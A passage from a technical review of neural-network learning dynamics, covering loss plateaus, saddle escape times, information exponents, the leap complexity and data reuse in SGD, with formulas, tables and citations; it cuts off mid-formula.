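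A student that starts exactly symmetric never leaves the plateau. Yoshida and Okada pointed out that random initialization gets closer to exact symmetry as d increases, and in their calculations the plateau was slightly longer for d = 10⁷ than for d = 10⁵. The typical asymmetry is ten times smaller at the higher dimension, which lengthens the plateau by ln 10, or about 2.3, time constants. Since α is the number of examples per input dimension, the total number of examples needed to escape grows roughly as d log d.

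A larger learning rate shortens the plateau proportionally, but only up to a limit. Above a rate of about 5.4/h (for large h), the student can no longer reach the perfect solution. Larger steps also leave each student vector with a random component outside the teacher's directions, which raises the error on the plateau. SGD noise persists on the symmetric plateau, unlike near the saddle at zero, because the neurons are active and the student still makes errors.

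When the teacher neurons are equally important, the student neurons all specialize at the same time and the loss has one plateau. If the teacher neurons differ in importance, the student leaves the symmetric state in several steps, starting with the most important teacher neuron, which can give the loss a staircase shape.

### Small networks inside larger ones

On the symmetric plateau, a student with h neurons computes h·g(w·x), which a network with one neuron could also compute. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved a more general result about networks with one hidden layer. Every zero-gradient point of a network with h − 1 hidden neurons gives rise to lines of such points in a network with h hidden neurons.

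One way to construct such a line is to split a neuron of the smaller network in two. If the neuron has input weights w and output weight v, the two new neurons both have input weights w, and their output weights are v₁ and v − v₁. The network computes the same function for every value of v₁. The gradient for each new output weight equals the gradient for the old one, and the gradient for each new set of input weights is a multiple of the old one. Since the old gradients were zero, the new ones are too, so changing v₁ traces out a line of zero-gradient points. When v₁ = 0, one of the two neurons has no effect on the output, like the inactive units in the saddle-to-saddle account of Zhang and colleagues.

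*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* restates a theorem that Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021. When a zero-gradient solution of a network with r neurons is copied into a larger network with h neurons, the copies form flat sets of dimension h − r. If the original solution is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, then every copy is also a strict saddle. If the original is a minimum, the theorem does not guarantee that its copies are strict saddles.

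Some of these sets can draw in training runs from a nonzero share of starting points, even though some directions lead away from them. Mathematicians call a set that attracts runs in this way a Milnor attractor. A plateau can therefore be hard to avoid even though training doesn't end there.

### Noise that makes neurons alike

SGD noise is often expected to help a network leave a saddle, but in a very small network it can have the opposite effect. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, studied the two-neuron network that Fukumizu and Amari had used as a minimal example:

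f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

The target was 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x), which this network can represent exactly. In many runs, w₁ and w₂ first approached each other. Under full gradient descent their difference shrinks steadily to zero, and the difference between v₁ and v₂ then has no tendency to change. Under online SGD, w₁ − w₂ keeps fluctuating around zero. To a good approximation, each step multiplies v₁ − v₂ by

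1 − 2ηr²x² / cosh⁴(px)

and adds a small fluctuating term. Here r is half the difference between w₁ and w₂, and p is their average. Because r is squared, fluctuations in either direction reduce v₁ − v₂, and the two neurons come to match in both their input and output weights. Sato and colleagues compare this to oscillators that fall into step because the same noise drives them.

They drew the inputs from Gaussian distributions with different variances. At a variance of 1, about 20 percent of runs were still near the state with matching neurons after 100,000 steps. Escape was fastest at a variance of about 0.07 and slower around 0.004 and 0.15.

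Changing the input variance also changes the average loss and the size of the gradient, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of noise. Slow escape at very low variance could be due to weak gradients alone. Varying the batch size while holding the input distribution fixed would be a cleaner test. The argument about v₁ − v₂ is stronger evidence that noise matters, because it compares full gradient descent with online SGD on the same problem.

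### A second saddle before overfitting

When the training set is finite, training can slow down a second time close to the correct answer. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* used the same two-neuron network with 100 fixed examples and full gradient descent. The target was 2 tanh(x), which needs only one neuron. The labels were exact in one version and had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the other.

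The runs with exact and noisy labels were almost identical through the early plateau and the slow stretch near the target function. The training loss then kept falling in the run with exact labels, but stayed nearly flat in the noisy run as that network drifted from the target towards a solution that fitted the label errors.

Training on noisy labels cannot end at the target function. The gradient of the training loss there is almost surely nonzero, because small changes to the weights can always fit part of the label errors. The target function's training loss averages 0.02, half the variance of the label errors, and the overfitted solution has a lower loss. In the experiments, the early plateau had two unstable directions and the region near the target typically had one, so the region near the target was harder for training to leave.

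The network gets worse on new data when it leaves this second flat stretch, but better when it leaves a symmetric plateau. Online SGD has no fixed set of label errors to fit, so it doesn't produce the second stage in this form.

### How the inputs change the plateau

Saad and Solla's inputs had the same variance in every direction, unlike most real data. Yoshida and Okada extended the overlap equations to inputs with any covariance matrix. For large d, the equations depend on the input distribution only through the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions.

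In their first comparison, Yoshida and Okada saw plateaus on Iris with a network of four hidden neurons, but not on MNIST with a network of 20. They trained each network from 100 random starts. Because the networks and the labels both differed, they ran a second comparison in which the student and teacher always had two hidden neurons and only the inputs came from the datasets. The curves still differed sharply between the two datasets.

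They then solved the equations for two hidden neurons. As the input variance fell, the plateau became lower and its length grew faster than the inverse of the variance. In a linear network, the learning time is exactly proportional to that inverse.

The plateau gets lower because g is almost linear for small inputs, and identical neurons can reproduce a sum of linear functions as well as distinct neurons can. For two neurons and a variance V in every direction, Saad and Solla's loss formula gives a plateau height of 0.0116 when V = 1 and 0.00006 when V = 0.1. The second value is about 0.1 percent of the loss of a student that outputs zero, so the plateau would be invisible on most plots with a linear scale. This supports Yoshida and Okada's suggestion that MNIST could have a plateau too low to notice.

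Another of their results points to a different explanation. When they held the average variance fixed and made half the eigenvalues larger and half smaller, the plateau became shorter. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2025) extended the analysis to a covariance matrix with L distinct eigenvalues, proportional to 1/l^(1+β) for l = 1, …, L and scaled to average 1. In a network with two hidden neurons, the plateau shrank as L increased and eventually disappeared.

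If the teacher vectors have equal strength and do not overlap, their formula for the escape time becomes

τ_esc = (π/2η) (2h − 1)^(1/2) (2h + 1)^(3/2) / ⟨λ²⟩

where ⟨λ²⟩ is the average squared eigenvalue. With the average eigenvalue fixed at 1, adding more eigenvalues from the power law concentrates the variance in a few strong directions, and ⟨λ²⟩ grows in proportion to L. For β = 1 it rises from 1 when L = 1 to 2.1, 6.9 and 26 when L = 4, 16 and 64, and the escape time falls by the same factors. The number of distinct eigenvalues therefore matters through the spread that it creates. Many nearly equal eigenvalues would have little effect.

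For large h and L, the escape time scales as h²/(ηL), whereas Saad and Solla's escape time grows in proportion to h. The extra factor of h comes from a difference in convention, because Worschech and Rosenow's equations contain η/h where Saad and Solla's contain η. With a single eigenvalue, the two formulas otherwise agree. How width affects the plateau therefore depends on whether the learning rate changes with width.

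The total length of the plateau also includes the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. Worschech and Rosenow used a formula that Biehl and colleagues had derived heuristically in 1996:

plateau length = τ_esc (D − ½ ln σ₀² + ½ ln d)

Here σ₀² is the variance of the initial student weights and D is a constant of order one. Making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by 2.3 escape times. When L grows in proportion to d, the plateau length can vary between random initializations no matter how large d is, because a few strong input directions account for much of the variance.

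The more general form of their escape-time formula also covers inputs with a single variance V. For small V, the escape time grows as 1/V³, which fits Yoshida and Okada's finding that it grows faster than 1/V. With two neurons, lowering V from 1 to 0.1 makes escape take about 260 times as long.

These results give opposite predictions for the length of a plateau on MNIST. Its low average variance should make the plateau long and low, while its wide spread of eigenvalues should make it short. The published curves do not show which effect is stronger. The clear plateau on Iris does not directly confirm the equations either, because they assume a large number of inputs and Iris has only four.

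### Wide networks learn collectively before they specialize

Saad and Solla's method becomes unwieldy for wide networks because the number of overlaps grows as the square of the width h. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) instead followed the statistical distribution of the overlaps. They let h and the input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. The student and teacher have the same width, and each neuron's output has the same fixed weight.

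They write the activation function g as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so each degree contributes separately to the loss. The student learns the linear part first and then the quadratic part. Its individual neurons begin to match individual teacher neurons only after that.

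For ReLU networks, the loss formula of Zhou and colleagues gives a starting loss of 0.68 and the following levels:

| Stage | What the student matches | Time in steps | ReLU loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The sum of the teacher's weight vectors | of order d/η | 0.18 |
| Quadratic | The teacher's weight vectors, up to a rotation that mixes them | of order d²/η | 0.023 |
| Specialization | Individual teacher neurons | of order h³/(η log h) | Lower |

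The quadratic part of the target depends on the sum of (b_i·x)² over all teacher neurons. Mixing the neurons by a rotation leaves this sum unchanged, so a student can learn it perfectly without matching any single teacher neuron. Each student neuron is then a mixture of many teacher neurons, and its overlap with each one is still small. By this stage, the ReLU network's loss has fallen by about 97 percent.

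Some networks skip a stage. Tanh has no quadratic part, so a tanh network goes directly from the linear stage to specialization. If the activation function has only linear and quadratic parts, the loss falls to zero without specialization.

The time to specialize depends on an exponent r, which is the lowest degree above two in the Hermite expansion of g. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Let ω be the overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match. On the quadratic plateau, the first two degrees no longer contribute to the average gradient, and ω grows roughly as

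dω/dt ∝ (η/(hd)) ω^(r−1)

A typical overlap is about 1/√h. However, each student neuron has h teacher neurons it could match, and the largest of its h overlaps is about √(log h / h). Integrating from this starting value gives a specialization time at a fixed learning rate of

t ~ h^(1+r/2) / (η (log h)^((r−2)/2))

SGD noise adds a further limit. It shrinks ω at a rate proportional to η²ω, so the overlap can grow only if η is at most of order (log h / h)^((r−2)/2). Training at a fixed fraction of this limit gives

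t ~ h^r / (log h)^(r−2)

The exponent r is the sum of three contributions. The factor 1/(hd) contributes 2, because each neuron supplies only a small part of the output and d is proportional to h. The slow growth from a small overlap and the smaller learning rate each contribute (r − 2)/2.

The narrow networks of Saad and Solla escape the plateau in logarithmic time because each overlap there is already sizeable, such as 0.26 for three neurons. A small difference between overlaps can then grow exponentially. In a wide network, the overlaps are close to zero. When r is 3 or more, this makes the growth rate close to zero too, so the escape time becomes a power of the width.

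Zhou and colleagues tested the fixed-rate formula with r from 3 to 6 and networks of up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs. The measured times followed the prediction at a learning rate of 0.1. If logarithms are ignored, doubling both width and dimension makes the predicted wait 5.7 times as long for r = 3 and 8 times as long for r = 4.

The agreement is better than the noise argument suggests, since the networks did not need a smaller learning rate as they grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call quadratic shielding. When noise pushes the weights away from the correct linear and quadratic parts, training quickly corrects the error, and less noise accumulates in ω. They estimate that for ReLU, shielding allows a learning rate about 75 times larger without changing the exponent. The estimate assumes that the weights stay exactly on the set where both parts are correct. Measurements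 of how far the overlaps wander over time support this assumption but do not prove it.

Specialization does not always lead to the teacher's solution, so a flat loss after it can be permanent. Beyond its linear part, ReLU has only even-degree terms, which have the same value for z and −z. A student neuron can therefore align with a teacher neuron or point in the opposite direction. Because the output weights are fixed, neurons that point the wrong way leave the network stuck at a positive loss. Tanh neurons end up with the correct sign, although some first form opposing pairs whose outputs cancel.

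A single student neuron learning from a single teacher neuron needs about d^(r−1) examples, where r is the target's information exponent, the lowest degree in its Hermite expansion. The wide network needs about h times as many, because each student neuron must learn one teacher neuron from labels that contain only the combined output of all h teacher neurons.

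## How sparsity and dimension set the wait

With 1,000 input coordinates, online SGD may need a few thousand examples to find the relevant direction for one target and a million for another that looks almost the same. The size of the first gradient explains most of the difference. In the simplest theory, the d input coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The results can change if the inputs are correlated or vary more along one direction.

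### One neuron and one direction

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian vectors with d dimensions and the correct answer is y = g(b·x), where b is an unknown vector of length 1. A single neuron computes g(w·x) with the same function g, and training keeps the length of w at 1. The average loss then depends only on the overlap m = w·b, which equals 1 when w = b. With random initial weights, m starts near 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.03 for d = 1,000.

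Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed how the loss depends on m. They expanded g in Hermite polynomials, the same expansion that Zhou and colleagues used for wide networks. If u_j is the coefficient of the degree-j polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, the average squared error is

L(m) = 2 Σ u_j² (1 − m^j)

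Its slope is a sum of terms proportional to m^(j−1), so when m is small the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient dominates. This degree is the information exponent, p. Near the start, gradient flow therefore gives

dm/dt = c m^(p−1),  with c = 2p u_p²

A ReLU or a sigmoid has p = 1. Both z² and |z| have p = 2, because they contain no linear term, and z³ − 3z has p = 3. A small change to g can change p a lot. For example, z³ has p = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes the linear term 3z.

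Solving the equation from m = 1/√d gives the time for the overlap to become sizeable:

- p = 1: t ≈ 1/c
- p = 2: t ≈ ln(d) / 2c
- p ≥ 3: t ≈ d^((p−2)/2) / ((p − 2)c)

For p = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, like the product of two small weights. For p = 3, it follows the same equation as the heads in linear attention.

This produces a plateau in the loss, which is proportional to 1 − m³ for g(z) = z³ − 3z. Fixing the length of w also multiplies the growth rate by 1 − m², which matters only near the end. With d = 1,000 and c = 1, the loss has fallen by 0.1 percent at t = 22, when the overlap m reaches 0.1. It has fallen by 12.5 percent at t = 30 (m = 0.5) and by 73 percent at t = 32 (m = 0.9).

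### Small steps make the wait longer

In gradient flow, the wait for p = 3 grows only as √d. Online SGD needs far more than √d examples because noise forces it to take small steps.

Each example moves w along its own input x, and almost all of x is irrelevant to the target. A step of size η adds a random vector with squared length of order η²d, at right angles to b. Scaling w back to length 1 then shrinks m by a fraction of order η²d. Meanwhile the average gradient raises m by about ηm^(p−1). The overlap can grow only if the gain exceeds the loss:

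η m^(p−1) > η² d m,  so η < m^(p−2) / d

For p = 1 or 2, this limit is about 1/d. For p ≥ 3 it is strictest at the start, where m = d^(−1/2), and it becomes d^(−p/2). Dividing the gradient-flow time by the largest allowed step gives the number of steps, and therefore of examples. For p ≥ 3,

d^((p−2)/2) × d^(p/2) = d^(p−1)

The table leaves out constant factors.

| p | Example of g(z) | Examples needed | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
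|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d ln d | 460 | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors. With far fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run. Their guarantee of success requires more examples than these rates, by a factor of log d for p = 2 and (log d)² for p ≥ 3. For p ≥ 3, their proof of failure assumes steps about as small as those derived above. If the step can be as large as 1/d, they rule out success only with fewer than about d^(p/2) examples.

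The neuron uses almost all the data to search for the direction. If training starts at m = 0.5, about d examples are enough for any p. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the neuron 300,000 examples to learn z² from a random start and 90 million to learn z³ − 3z. From m = 0.5, it learned either function within 1.5 million examples. The escape time also varied from run to run. At the largest allowed step size, the noise along b adds up over the plateau to about d^(−1/2), which is as large as the initial overlap, so chance can speed up or delay the escape.

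The sign of the initial overlap matters too. If p is 3 and m starts below zero, dm/dt is still positive, so m moves towards zero, where the gradient vanishes. Half of all random starts have this problem. A network with many neurons largely avoids it, because its output weights have both signs and some neurons start with the right combination of output weight and overlap.

### Does the limit hold for ordinary SGD?

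Ordinary training does not rescale the weights after every step, and real networks have more than one neuron. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved that the limit still holds without this rescaling for a broad set of predictors. SGD then needs at least about d^(p−1) examples, or d if p is 1, up to logarithmic factors.

Their argument compares training with a random walk. For one neuron, the gradient on each example is a number a_t times the input x_t, so after T steps the weights are

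w_T = w₀ − η Σ a_t x_t

If every a_t were the same constant and the inputs were Gaussian, w would be equally likely to move in any direction, and its overlap with b would stay near 1/√d. In real training, a_t depends on the current example and on all earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir showed that w still behaves much like a random walk, provided that the average gradient is weak and that rare, very large values of a_t do not dominate. Under these conditions, the later layers can have any form, and another method can even train them.

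The same method applies to targets that oscillate along one direction, which extend parity to continuous inputs. Barzilai and Shamir proved that standard SGD on a two-layer network cannot learn these targets from a number of examples polynomial in d.

### How one coordinate helps the next

A target that depends on several coordinates can produce several waits, and learning one coordinate can shorten the wait for another. Two targets on inputs of +1 and −1 show how:

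- the product x₁x₂x₃
- the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both functions depend on the same three coordinates. A method with fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that a two-layer network trained by SGD behaves differently.

For a neuron with activation function σ and small weights, the gradient changes weight w_i at a rate proportional to the average of y x_i σ′(w·x) while the network's output is small. Each coordinate of x averages to zero, but its square is always 1, so a term in this average is nonzero only if every coordinate in it appears an even number of times.

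For the target x₁x₂x₃, multiplying by x₁ leaves x₂x₃. The missing copies of x₂ and x₃ have to come from the expansion of σ′(w·x), which supplies them with the factor w₂w₃. If the output weight and the derivatives of σ at zero all equal 1, then to lowest order

dw₁/dt = w₂w₃,  dw₂/dt = w₁w₃,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂

Each weight grows slowly while the other two are small. If all three start at 1/√d, they reach 1 at t = √d − 1, which is 9 for d = 100 and about 31 for d = 1,000. The product of three coordinates therefore behaves like a single direction with p = 3, and noise lengthens its wait in the same way.

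The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ gives

dw₁/dt = 1,  dw₂/dt = w₁,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂

The term x₁ produces a gradient on the first weight, w₁, from the start. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ produces a gradient on w₂, and once both have grown, x₁x₂x₃ produces one on w₃. If the weights start at zero, the solutions are w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8. They reach 1 at t = 1, 1.4 and 1.7, whatever the value of d. The equations leave out the decrease in the error as the network learns, but they show why the wait doesn't grow with dimension.

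The activation function has to supply the necessary terms. Tanh has a zero second derivative at the origin, so in a tanh neuron without a bias, w₁ does not push w₂ as it does here. Shifting the activation sideways avoids the problem, and Abbe and colleagues did this with a sigmoid in their simulations.

### The merged-staircase property

Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. In the 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property. So does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, since the last term adds no new coordinate. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it, because x₃x₄ adds two new coordinates in any ordering.

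For a fixed number of relevant coordinates, a two-layer network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has the property. This result applies to networks in the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over many neurons and training follows a smooth limiting equation. As d grows, the initial weights on the relevant coordinates shrink to zero. If two new coordinates always appear together in the target, the gradient for each one's weight is zero while the other's weight is zero, so in the limit neither weight grows.

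The property is also nearly sufficient, except for some targets whose symmetry keeps the network from distinguishing coordinates. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limiting equation, the weights on x₁ and x₂ remain equal, and so do those on x₃ and x₄. The network then gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, but only x₁x₃ is in the target, so the error cannot reach zero.

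Such exceptions disappear if the coefficients change slightly. In simulations of the limiting equation, the network failed to learn x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, but it succeeded when the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ were 0.99 and 1.01. Abbe and colleagues proved that the choices of coefficients that cause failure have measure zero.

The general proof trains the two layers one after the other and uses a polynomial activation whose degree is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, for three relevant coordinates. For simple chains such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a smooth activation with enough nonzero derivatives is sufficient.

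A target with the merged-staircase property need not produce a staircase in the loss. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the four-term chain that ends in x₁x₂x₃x₄, with d = 100, it learned the terms in order of degree, but the wait before each term need not lengthen as d grows. Long plateaus appear when the target is missing steps.

### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined a measure of the size of the missing steps, called the leap. For a given order of the terms, the relevant number is the most new coordinates that any one term adds. The leap is the smallest value of this maximum over all orders.

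For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4 because its terms add one, two and four new coordinates. The product x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, and every nonconstant function with the merged-staircase property has leap 1.

With Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts as many times as its degree. For a target that depends on one coordinate, the leap therefore equals the information exponent. The information exponent describes only the gradient at the start of training, while the leap also depends on what the network has already learned.

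Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

examples, up to logarithmic factors and apart from exceptional coefficients. The conjecture covers fully connected networks with random initial weights that favour no direction.

The number of arithmetic operations is larger because each example requires a gradient with d components for every neuron. For a network of fixed size, the conjectured total is d^max(leap, 2). The next table applies both formulas, without constants and logarithms, to three targets that depend on the same six coordinates, with d = 100.

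| Target | Leap | Examples | Operations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |

Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to the full product makes the target look more complicated but reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a million. A kernel method would need about 10¹² examples for any of the three targets.

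Sparsity therefore affects the wait through the largest leap. For a single product of k coordinates, the leap is k, and each additional coordinate multiplies the number of examples needed by d. For a full chain of products, adding coordinates does not change the power of d.

Having more relevant coordinates can still make the target harder to fit. The 2022 guarantee for two-layer networks contains a factor of e^(e^P), where P is the number of relevant coordinates, and this factor is already about 500 million at P = 3. The loss also does not always fall as soon as a network finds the right coordinates. In the 2023 experiments, a two-layer network quickly found the three coordinates of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but had trouble fitting the separate terms, and a five-layer network did better.

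### What the proofs cover

Abbe and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Their targets are nested, with each term containing the one before and adding a leap of at least 2. They trained the first layer before the second, kept the biases fixed, and limited the size of the first-layer weights, which would otherwise keep growing while the second layer was still untrained.

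Under these conditions, the first layer learns the coordinates one group at a time, and the total number of steps matches the conjecture up to logarithmic factors. When the target is a single product and first-layer training stops too early, a network with a modest number of neurons cannot fit the target, however well the second layer is trained.

The proof is less exact about each individual plateau. The largest leap, D, sets the step size at about d^(−D/2), and a smaller leap l then takes about

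d^((l + D)/2 − 1)

steps instead of d^(l−1). If a target has a leap of 2 followed by a leap of 4, for instance, the first wait grows as d² instead of roughly d. When the leaps increase in size, changing the step size between stages removes this extra wait. Abbe and colleagues observed that practical networks seem to achieve the shorter waits with a constant step size, and they do not have an explanation. The case in which a large leap comes before a smaller one also remains open.

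### Experiments with missing steps

One experiment in the 2023 paper produced a clear staircase. The target, with d = 100 and ±1 inputs, was a sum of four terms: x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. A two-layer network with 300 neurons, both layers trained together at a constant step size, learned x₁ after roughly d steps, the second and third terms on a scale of d³ steps, and the last on a scale of d⁴. These step counts fit the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. In further runs with a five-layer network and dimensions from 50 to 400, the plateaus became more prominent as d grew.

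In their 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues removed steps from the four-term chain and again set d to 100:

| Target | Leap | Observed escape | Conjectured scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | about d², or 10,000 examples | d log d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | about d^2.7, or 250,000 examples | d² |

Under the limiting equation for infinite d, the network never learned the missing coordinates, while the finite network eventually did because its initial weights on them were small but not zero.

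Both observed powers are higher than the conjectured ones, but this does not contradict the conjecture. All the runs used d = 100, so the exponents only restate two sample counts as powers of 100 and do not measure how the wait grows with d. A constant factor of 25 would turn d² into d^2.7. The same factor would turn d ln d into about 11,500 examples, close to the 10,000 observed. The theoretical rates are also for a step size suited to the target, but the networks kept the settings from the run on the full chain. The runs do support the conjectured order, since the wait was much longer for the larger leap.

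The 2022 paper had conjectured a slower increase, d^(leap/2), for leaps above 2. The 2023 paper replaced this rate with a new conjecture for online SGD but kept it as a guess for training that reuses examples.

### Why using an example twice can help

Reusing examples matters because online SGD makes limited use of the label. If we ignore the network's own output, the gradient of the squared error on an example is proportional to y times a function of x and the weights. The target therefore affects SGD only through averages of such products. For ±1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved in 2023 that any algorithm restricted to noisy averages of this kind needs about d^leap queries. For Gaussian inputs, they proved only that it needs about d^(leap/2).

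This bound is suggestive for SGD but does not apply to it directly, because an adversary can choose the noise in such proofs, whereas SGD's noise comes from random examples. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this difference can matter, since Abbe and Sandon showed that SGD can learn parities on a specially constructed network, although no algorithm limited to noisy averages can do so efficiently.

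An algorithm that uses y² can learn some targets much faster. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, where z = b·x, then y² = z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z². The information exponent of y is 3, but that of y² is 2. The Hermite expansion of y³ has a linear term, so y³ has information exponent 1.

The generative exponent, p*, is the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by applying a function to the label. It is never higher than p, and for z³ − 3z it is 1. If the target is even, such as z², every function of the label is also even, so p* is at least 2.

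Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, analysed how ordinary-looking training can bring in powers of the label. One way is to use each example twice. The algorithm takes a trial step of size η₁, recomputes the gradient on the same example, and uses the new gradient to update the original weights.

The trial step changes w·x by about η₁d y σ′(w·x), because the squared length of x is close to d. The second gradient therefore contains

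y σ′(z + η₁d y σ′(z)) ≈ y σ′(z) + η₁d y² σ′(z) σ″(z)

where z now stands for w·x. The squared label appears with a weight of η₁d. If η₁ is much smaller than 1/d, this term is weak, and the original term in y may still determine the wait.

### A transition in the learning rate

Tsiolis and colleagues also proposed a variant that they call alternating SGD. For each new example, it takes a trial step on the output weight and then uses the changed output weight to compute the gradient for the first layer. This again introduces y², now with weight η₁. If p₂ is the information exponent of y², the number of examples is the smaller of

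d^max(p − 1, 1)  and  d^max(p₂ − 1, 1) / η₁²

up to logarithmic factors. For z³ − 3z, these are d² and d/η₁². They are equal at η₁ = d^(−1/2), so below this learning rate the wait does not depend on η₁, and above it the wait shrinks as 1/η₁². For d = 1,000, the formula gives a million examples at any rate below about 0.03, 100,000 at a rate of 0.1 and 1,000 at a rate of 1.

Tsiolis and colleagues call this a phase transition. The learning rate varies while the data distribution stays fixed. The number of examples changes continuously, and only its dependence on the learning rate changes abruptly.

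For the algorithm that uses each example twice, the transition for z³ − 3z occurs at η₁ = d^(−3/2). The wait is shortest when η₁ is near 1/d, where the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d. Earlier work by other groups showed that this algorithm can learn any polynomial target that depends on one direction with roughly d examples, if its learning rates are large enough.

The result does not conflict with Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound, which covers SGD whose gradients use weights fixed before the example arrives. Alternating SGD first updates the output weight on an example, then uses the new weight to compute the first layer's gradient on the same example.

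The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation and weights rescaled to length 1 after every step. The loss is 1 minus the product of the prediction and the label, which behaves much like squared error when the output weights are small. The dominant terms must have the right sign, or they push the neuron away from the target. The main learning rate must also be small enough to limit the effect of the noise, as in ordinary online SGD.

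To test the prediction, Tsiolis and colleagues trained one neuron, using z³ − 3z as both the target and the activation. They used 25, 50 and 75 dimensions, an initial overlap of exactly 1/√d, batches of 128 fresh examples and 50 learning rates. They counted a run as successful if the overlap reached 0.5, and averaged over 10 runs.

For both algorithms, the number of examples stayed flat at small trial steps and then fell as a power of η₁. The transition moved to smaller η₁ as d grew, and it came earlier when the algorithm used each example twice. These results agree with the theory, but they are a weak test of the exponents because the predicted threshold for alternating SGD moves only from 0.20 to 0.12 between d = 25 and d = 75. The neuron also had the correct function built in, which a network in practice would not.

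### When the whole training set is reused

Reusing data does not automatically replace p by p*. Full-batch gradient flow uses every example at every moment, yet the best proven upper bounds for it on the squared loss still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis and colleagues see this as a sign that step size matters as well as reuse, since gradient flow takes infinitely small steps. But these upper bounds may be loose, so they do not prove that gradient flow is this slow.

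Reusing examples can also help when no change to the label lowers the exponent. For the even target z², both p and p* equal 2, and one-pass SGD needs about d log d examples. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* whether full-batch training can remove the log d factor.

With z² as both target and activation, and a loss equal to minus the product of label and prediction, it cannot. Gradient flow on the sphere then moves w towards the leading eigenvector of the matrix

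(2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ

A single example with an unusually large label can dominate this matrix. The largest of n labels is of order log n. Before dividing by n, that example contributes about d log n along its own input direction, while the signal contributes about n along b. Unless n is at least of order d log d, the leading eigenvector has almost no overlap with b, and training longer does not help.

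If z² is truncated so that large values no longer count, however, full-batch gradient flow finds the direction from a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. Kovačević and colleagues also found that, with the truncated function, ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss from small initial weights recovers the direction exactly from about d examples in about log d steps.

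The plateau remains because the number of steps grows with log d, even though the number of distinct examples does not. Each full-batch step uses all of the roughly d examples, and each example's gradient takes about d operations, so the total is on the order of d² log d operations. One-pass SGD needs a total of the same order, so in this case reusing examples saves data but not computation.

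## Thresholds in the data distribution

When a network trained by online SGD suddenly learns a feature, the examples so far may have only just provided enough evidence for it, or they may have provided enough long before and SGD was slow to use it. We can't tell which from the learning curve alone, because training time and sample size grow together. Knowing the best result that any method could get from the same examples helps separate the two cases.

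### The fewest examples that reveal a feature

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated this limit for a teacher network with one hidden layer:

y = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_kσ(w_k·x) + noise

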